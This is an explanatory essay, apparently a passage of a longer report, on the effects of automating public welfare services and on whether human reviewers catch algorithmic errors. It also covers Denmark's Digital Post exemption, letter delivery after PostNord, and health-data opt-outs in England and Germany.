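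In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer (2023) used records of nearly three million recipients to compare the automated counties with the others before and after the change. The comparison matters because a recession was pushing people onto benefits across the state at the time, which could have hidden automation's effect in the statewide totals. One year after automation, food stamp enrolment was 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, cash assistance enrolment was 24% lower, and enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, was 4% lower.

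Wu and Meyer attribute most of the difference between programmes to how hard it was to renew each benefit. People who lost existing benefits tended to be needier, while those who failed to get onto a programme tended to be less needy. Looking only at the average recipient would have hidden both effects. Most of the loss in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the state abandoned the system and restored human help.

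The state chose which counties went first, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. It also cannot separate the effect of the software from that of private management or the loss of a familiar caseworker, because Indiana made these changes together.

### Whether a person corrects the machine

An override or a human review is useful only if the official notices that the machine is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to catch such errors. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software and blame the staff. He proposed that, before using the software, an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and then submit its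 case to public review.

Green drew partly on experiments he had run with Yiling Chen. In 2019 they asked members of the public to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. People who saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they judged both its accuracy and their own poorly. But the participants were online volunteers with no experience of the work and only a short description of each defendant.

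Trained staff with other information can be better at disregarding a system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores telephone reports of child neglect, and a technical fault once caused it to show some wrong scores. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that call workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The workers had heard the caller and could look up the family's history.

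In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But when people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. This fits both earlier findings, since the Allegheny workers had information the software lacked, while Green's volunteers had less information than the algorithm.

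Most of those experiments used narrower systems than today's language models. Two from 2025 used systems closer to those that agencies are now buying. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six medical cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73% and the others 85%, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI and could ignore the advice.

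In the other experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Some participants had to correct any error they reported, while the rest only had to report it. Those who had to correct errors accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors, and paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. Many agencies create the same incentive when they let an official approve the software's result with one click but require a written justification to change it. Requiring a short reason for both choices would reduce that incentive.

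Neither experiment involved benefits officials, and both used models much less capable than those of late 2026. No published trial appears to have tested such officials with a current model. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch, because an official who finds an error in one file in 500, rather than one in ten, may stop reading closely.

Overall accuracy is also an incomplete measure for public benefits. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer corrects 50 of the wrong refusals but mistakenly approves 45 of the 900 ineligible claimants. Errors fall only from 100 to 95, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would show almost no benefit from the review, even though 50 more eligible claimants are paid. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on the size of the payments and on how much worse it is to refuse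 an eligible claimant than to pay an ineligible one.

### The trial that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly given some claimants a legal right to decline an automated system and compared them with claimants who had no such right. The Jharkhand experiment randomised when a compulsory check began, and the Andhra Pradesh experiment randomised the introduction of a new system alongside the old one. The experiments on reviewers varied the advice people saw or the work required to make a correction.

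A government could test an opt-out right by introducing it in randomly chosen districts a year before the rest, so that nobody would go without it permanently. The trial should count everyone entitled to the benefit, including people who never opt out, because the right might also change how carefully the agency runs the main system. Detecting a fall in exclusion errors from 5% to 4% would require about 6,700 claimants in each group if the government assigned them individually, and considerably more if it assigned whole districts.

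The effect on oversight would be harder to test. A country usually has one benefits agency and one login, and a national manager may respond to opt-outs in the trial districts by fixing the system everywhere. Districts without the right to opt out would then improve too, and the trial would understate the right's benefit.

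## Who opts out, and how many

Without a trial of an opt-out right, the closest evidence is the number of people who have left a system. Denmark has counted them for over a decade. Since November 2014, its authorities have sent official mail, including hospital appointments and school places, through Digital Post, an electronic mailbox that residents receive at 15 and must by law read. In early 2026, 4,860,331 people were registered and 238,479 were exempt, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data*, so about 4.7% of the two groups combined still got their official mail on paper.

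### Eight grounds and a visit to the municipality

To get an exemption, a Dane must go to the municipality in person, show identification and sign a statement that at least one of eight grounds applies. Life in Denmark's *Digital Post*, a page on the government's English-language portal, lists them:

- a disability that prevents use of the mailbox
- no computer, smartphone or tablet at home
- permanent departure from Denmark
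- no registered permanent address there
- limited Danish
- practical difficulty in getting the electronic ID
- no adequate internet connection
- other special circumstances

Disliking the system is not a listed ground for exemption, unless a municipality accepts it as a special circumstance. But applicants do not have to say which ground applies to them, so the check seems light. Someone who cannot travel can send a helper with a signed power of attorney. The exemption never expires, and since June 2023 it has also covered many compulsory online forms, such as those for reporting a move or claiming housing benefit.

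The exemption covers only contact with public authorities, so banks and insurers can ignore it. In a poll of 2,017 Danes for Ældre Sagen (DaneAge), a membership organisation for older people, 66% agreed that exempt people should be able to deal with private companies offline too (Ældre Sagen, 2026).

Finland made official mail digital by default in April 2026, but anyone there can return to paper at any time, according to Suomi.fi's *Priority of digital mail*. Finns don't need a reason, unlike Danes, who have to give one once. However, Finns may have to repeat the choice. It lasts six months, after which logging in to any government service reactivates the digital mailbox, according to Job Market Finland's *Official mail will primarily be delivered digitally starting in 2026*.

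### From half a million to 238,479

About a year after the Danish switch, half a million people were exempt and 4.2 million were enrolled, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Quarter of a million people ignoring their digital post*. The exempt share, nearly 11%, matches the 11% in a survey of about 5,500 people reported in Danmarks Statistik's *Ni ud af ti kommunikerer digitalt med det offentlige* (2015). Most exempt people were old, and their most common reason was having no computer at home. By October 2024, the exempt share had fallen to 5.4% of people aged 15 and over, according to *Hjælp til offentlige digitale løsninger* (2025) by Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the same digital agency under its Danish name.

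Deaths alone could explain a drop of 260,000 in eleven years, since between 55,000 and 60,000 people die in Denmark each year, most of them old. The fall therefore does not show that these people came to accept Digital Post. The people who have since reached old age had often used computers at work. The share of people aged 75 to 89 who say they receive Digital Post rose from 54% in 2017 to 85% in 2025, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Tilliden til den digitale offentlige sektor 2025* (2025), but many of the 2025 group were still under 75 in 2017.

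Age still makes a large difference. In 2025, 19% of people aged 75 to 84 and 46% of those aged 85 to 89 used no public digital services, compared with 2% to 6% in younger groups. Among these non-users, 45% of those aged 75 to 84 and 63% of those aged 85 to 89 said they were exempt. So at least 9% of all people aged 75 to 84, and 29% of all those aged 85 to 89, had an exemption.

Ældre Sagen's *Ældres anvendelse af IT i 2025* (2026) reports that 2% of the Danish population, but 32% of people aged 85 to 89, had not used the internet in the past year. Among people of that age who had ever been online, only 34% knew how to install an app. The figures come from a survey that Statistics Denmark ran between April and July 2025 for the digital agency and Ældre Sagen, which paid for some of the questions. Statistics Denmark contacted 10,500 people aged 15 to 89 online or by telephone, and 4,015 answered.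 Exclusion is probably more common than these figures indicate, because the survey left out everyone over 89 and people who avoid websites may also avoid questionnaires.

Other figures for exclusion are much higher because they measure something broader. Based on a 2023 survey, Statistics Denmark's *Digitalisation* classes 23% of people aged 15 to 89, or almost 1.14 million, as "digitally limited". These people had not been online for a year or felt limited in at least one of seven activities, such as online shopping, so someone who reads Digital Post but struggles with online shops would count. For dealings with the state alone, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *borgere der har svært ved den digitale kontakt med det offentlige 2025* estimates that 16.5% have difficulty: 10% use public digital services but struggle with them, and 6.5% do not use them at all.

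### Unread mailboxes and helpful relatives

Opt-out statistics leave out people who don't use a service but have no formal exemption. In the year after the switch to digital mail, about 246,000 Danes had not opened their digital mailboxes, and 172,000 of them had never clicked on them. They were mostly young, disadvantaged or not Danish-speaking. The authorities sent them paper reminders, but they were still officially users. Under Danish law, a message counts as delivered once it is in the mailbox, whether or not anyone reads it.

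A similar gap exists today. Only a third of the people who use no public digital services are exempt from Digital Post. Most of the others, who number more than 200,000, presumably have a mailbox they do not open themselves. The agency thinks relatives help many of them. This is plausible, since about 250,000 people have given a relative or helper permission to read their mail, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Citizens can now write Digital Post on behalf of their loved ones*.

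The state can count someone as a digital user when her daughter actually uses the services for her. This arrangement works well for many families and is often quicker than paper. But the daughter also sees her mother's hospital letters and benefit decisions, which could be dangerous if the helper is controlling or dishonest. About 7% of the people who struggle with digital services, nearly 60,000 people, have no close relative who could help, although some may have a friend who can.

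### Who carries the letters now

Exempt people could rely on PostNord, the state-owned postal company, until it delivered its last Danish letter on 30 December 2025, after 401 years of public mail. PostNord's letters had fallen from nearly 1.5 billion in 2000 to 110 million in 2024 (Rollason 2025, *Denmark becomes first country in world to end letter delivery*). DAO, a private newspaper and parcel delivery company, is now the only nationwide letter carrier. If no company offers letter delivery, the law requires the government to find one that will.

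Denmark abolished its universal service obligation, the duty to provide a postal service everywhere, in January 2024. A nationwide carrier must still offer at least one letter or parcel product at the same price across the country, but it can choose the price, according to Copenhagen Economics' *Two years without the postal USO in Denmark* (2026). Authorities pay for the letters they send, but exempt people have to pay to reply. The cheapest letter cost 12 kroner in 2023. DAO's first price, in 2024, was 20 kroner, plus 10 for delivery to the recipient's own letterbox. The red street mailboxes have gone, so people must take letters to a shop or pay for home collection, which they order online or through an app.

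Many exempt people may not have known about the change. Two weeks before it happened, Ældre Sagen wrote to the transport minister to complain that the official information was on a website (*Hjælp til de mennesker, som er fritaget for digital post*, 2025). The transport authority had told Ældre Sagen that it did not plan to provide any more information, and the carriers could not write to exempt people because they had no access to the list of names.

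The service started badly, with about 15,000 enquiries to DAO about delays in January 2026, but DAO's director said in July that the number was close to zero, according to B.T.'s *Klager over forsinkede breve er faldet fra 15.000 til tæt på nul* (2026). An independent test in April partly supports him. Lindemose's *Kvalitetsmåling af brevområdet maj 2026* (2026) reports that a research company sent 1,205 letters for the transport authority and 98.3% arrived within five working days, above the 93% that the old obligation required. But only 57% arrived within two days, compared with 88% in a test in May 2025, before DAO took over PostNord's letters.

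The test covered letters between private people, with printed addresses and recipients recruited through a web panel, so it does not measure how well DAO delivers a municipality's bulk mail to people who are offline. In August, Copenhagen Municipality ended its agreement with DAO because of delivery problems, according to B.T.'s *Københavns Kommune stopper brug af Dao til omdeling af breve* (2026).

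Most letters in Denmark cannot be going to the 5% of people exempt from Digital Post, although Copenhagen Economics describes letters as now mainly reaching them. DAO expected to carry around 80 million letters in 2026, according to TRT World's *Denmark's postal service halts letter deliveries, ending 400-year legacy*, which would be 335 for each exempt person if they received them all. Authorities sent 253.8 million Digital Post messages in 2025, or about 52 for each registered person. If exempt people received letters from authorities at the same rate, they would get 12.4 million a year, about 16% of DAO's total. The right to paper therefore depends heavily on banks, companies and private people continuing to post letters. If they stop, the state will probably have to pay much more to reach the people it has exempted. Copenhagen Economics doubts that exempt people's mail alone could support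 a commercial delivery network to every household.

### Withholding health data

England and Germany let patients withhold their health data. This differs from opting out of a digital service because these patients still see the same doctor in the usual way, so the opt-out figures don't measure demand for in-person or paper services.

England's national data opt-out began in May 2018. It stops the health service from using a patient's confidential information for research and planning, with some exceptions. Patients can register online in a few minutes without giving a reason. In the spring of 2021, just under 3% of patients had opted out, including over a million whose earlier objections had been carried over. The government then announced that it would collect patient records from every general practice in a central database. Doctors and campaigners publicised the plan, and more than a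 million people opted out in June. The rate rose to about 5% and later settled slightly above that.

The online form had existed for three years, so opting out took the same effort as before. The surge came from the publicity and from the plan itself, and the count does not show how much each contributed. Some of the new objectors might have opted out earlier if they had known they could.

Germany's electronic patient record shows the effect of the default. From 2021 people with public health insurance could ask for a record, but they had to set up an app and prove their identity, and only about 1% did. In 2025 the insurers created a record for everyone who did not object. About 5% objected, so roughly 70 million people got a record, and public opinion cannot have changed enough in a few months to explain the increase.

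Few people with a record used it. By the summer of 2025, several of the largest insurers had created about 44 million records, but only around 1.2 million people had set up the access needed to view theirs. People got a record without doing anything, but they needed the app and the identity check to see what was in it. Lack of interest must also explain part of the difference, because healthy people have little reason to read their medical files.

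| | Danish Digital Post | English data opt-out | German patient record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people decline | Official mail in a digital mailbox | Use of their records for research and planning | A shared electronic record |
| What they must do | Visit the municipality and claim a listed ground | Fill in a form, with no reason | Tell their insurer, with no reason |
| Share who have opted out | 4.7% | Slightly over 5% | About 5% |
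| What they get instead | Paper letters | The same care | The same care, with records kept by each doctor |

The rates are probably similar by coincidence. Most Danes with an exemption cannot easily use the digital mailbox, while English patients who opted out could have left their data in the system by doing nothing. Denmark's rate might be much higher if people could go online and choose paper mail without giving a reason, as they can in Finland.

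### Why a low rate is ambiguous

Satisfaction is one possible reason why so few Danes opt out. In 2025, 81% of people surveyed were satisfied with Digital Post, and 75% of those aged 15 to 89 preferred to deal with the state digitally, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Numbers and Statistics*. These figures suggest that most Danes would keep using Digital Post even if opting out were easy.

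People can prefer a website without wanting it to be the only route. In the 2025 survey, over 80% of people aged 35 to 89 said it was important to be able to speak to a person as well, as did almost 75% of those aged 16 to 34. Some people also feel forced to use digital solutions they do not want. In a survey by Ældre Sagen (2023), 40% of people aged 75 or over said digitalisation made them feel this way, as did more than a quarter of younger adults.

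Some Danes may also not opt out because they don't know they can. The published surveys do not show how many people know about the exemption, but they do cover awareness of digital powers of attorney, which let a relative deal with the state on someone's behalf. Of the people who struggle, 47% knew about them, compared with 64% of everyone else.

The procedure could deter others. A trip to the municipality is hardest for people who are housebound, and finding a helper and completing a power of attorney takes some organisation. The agency publishes the number of people exempt but not the number who applied, so the figures don't show how many were refused.

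Finally, people may fear that they will get worse service on paper. A digital message about a hospital appointment arrives at once, while a letter may take five days. After the delays of January 2026, someone with a serious illness might reasonably have kept a digital mailbox she disliked.

In 2025, only 10% of non-users, or about 0.6% of the population, actively distrusted public digital services, while 58% of non-users said they trusted them, compared with 86% of users. Rather than distrusting the services, most non-users seem to stay away because they find them too difficult, which is also the assumption behind the Danish exemption.

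### How much 5% can do

The total number of people exempt from Digital Post changes slowly, so it is a poor warning of trouble. If Digital Post began losing messages, few exempt people would notice, and most of the others would complain or ask a relative before applying for an indefinite exemption. The number of new applications each month, with the reasons people gave, would be a better warning.

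England's opt-out worked better as a signal because people could use it quickly and the health service published the count every month. The opt-outs added to a protest that had already begun, with doctors' organisations and a threatened lawsuit also putting pressure on the government. It postponed its collection of patient records from doctors in June 2021, before that month's opt-out figures were out, and dropped the start date altogether in July.

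The people who leave are also a poor comparison group for those who stay. In Denmark, 43% of non-users are 75 or older, so if exempt people missed more hospital appointments than registered ones, their age and health might be the reason. In England, medical studies of the remaining records may be misleading if patients who opt out are healthier or sicker than average, and researchers cannot check the missing records.

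An agency that listened only to the people who opt out would also misjudge what everyone else needs. Among Danish users who had needed help in 2024, most of those aged 45 or over said they needed it mainly because the contact was digital, but 62% of those aged 15 to 24 said they would have needed help anyway. A person at a counter or on the telephone might help a 20-year-old who does not know which office deals with housing benefit, but a paper letter would not.

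Even a small number of exempt people can preserve part of a fallback, because to reach them Danish authorities still need up-to-date postal addresses, a way to print letters and a company to deliver them. Replacing Digital Post completely would mean posting about 4.9 million extra letters a week. DAO expects to carry about 1.5 million, so a backlog would build up almost at once. If one message in ten were urgent and authorities posted only those, they would add about 490,000 letters a week, about a third of the volume DAO expects. That might be manageable for a few weeks if the authorities had decided beforehand which messages were urgent and could still read the addresses while the main system was down.
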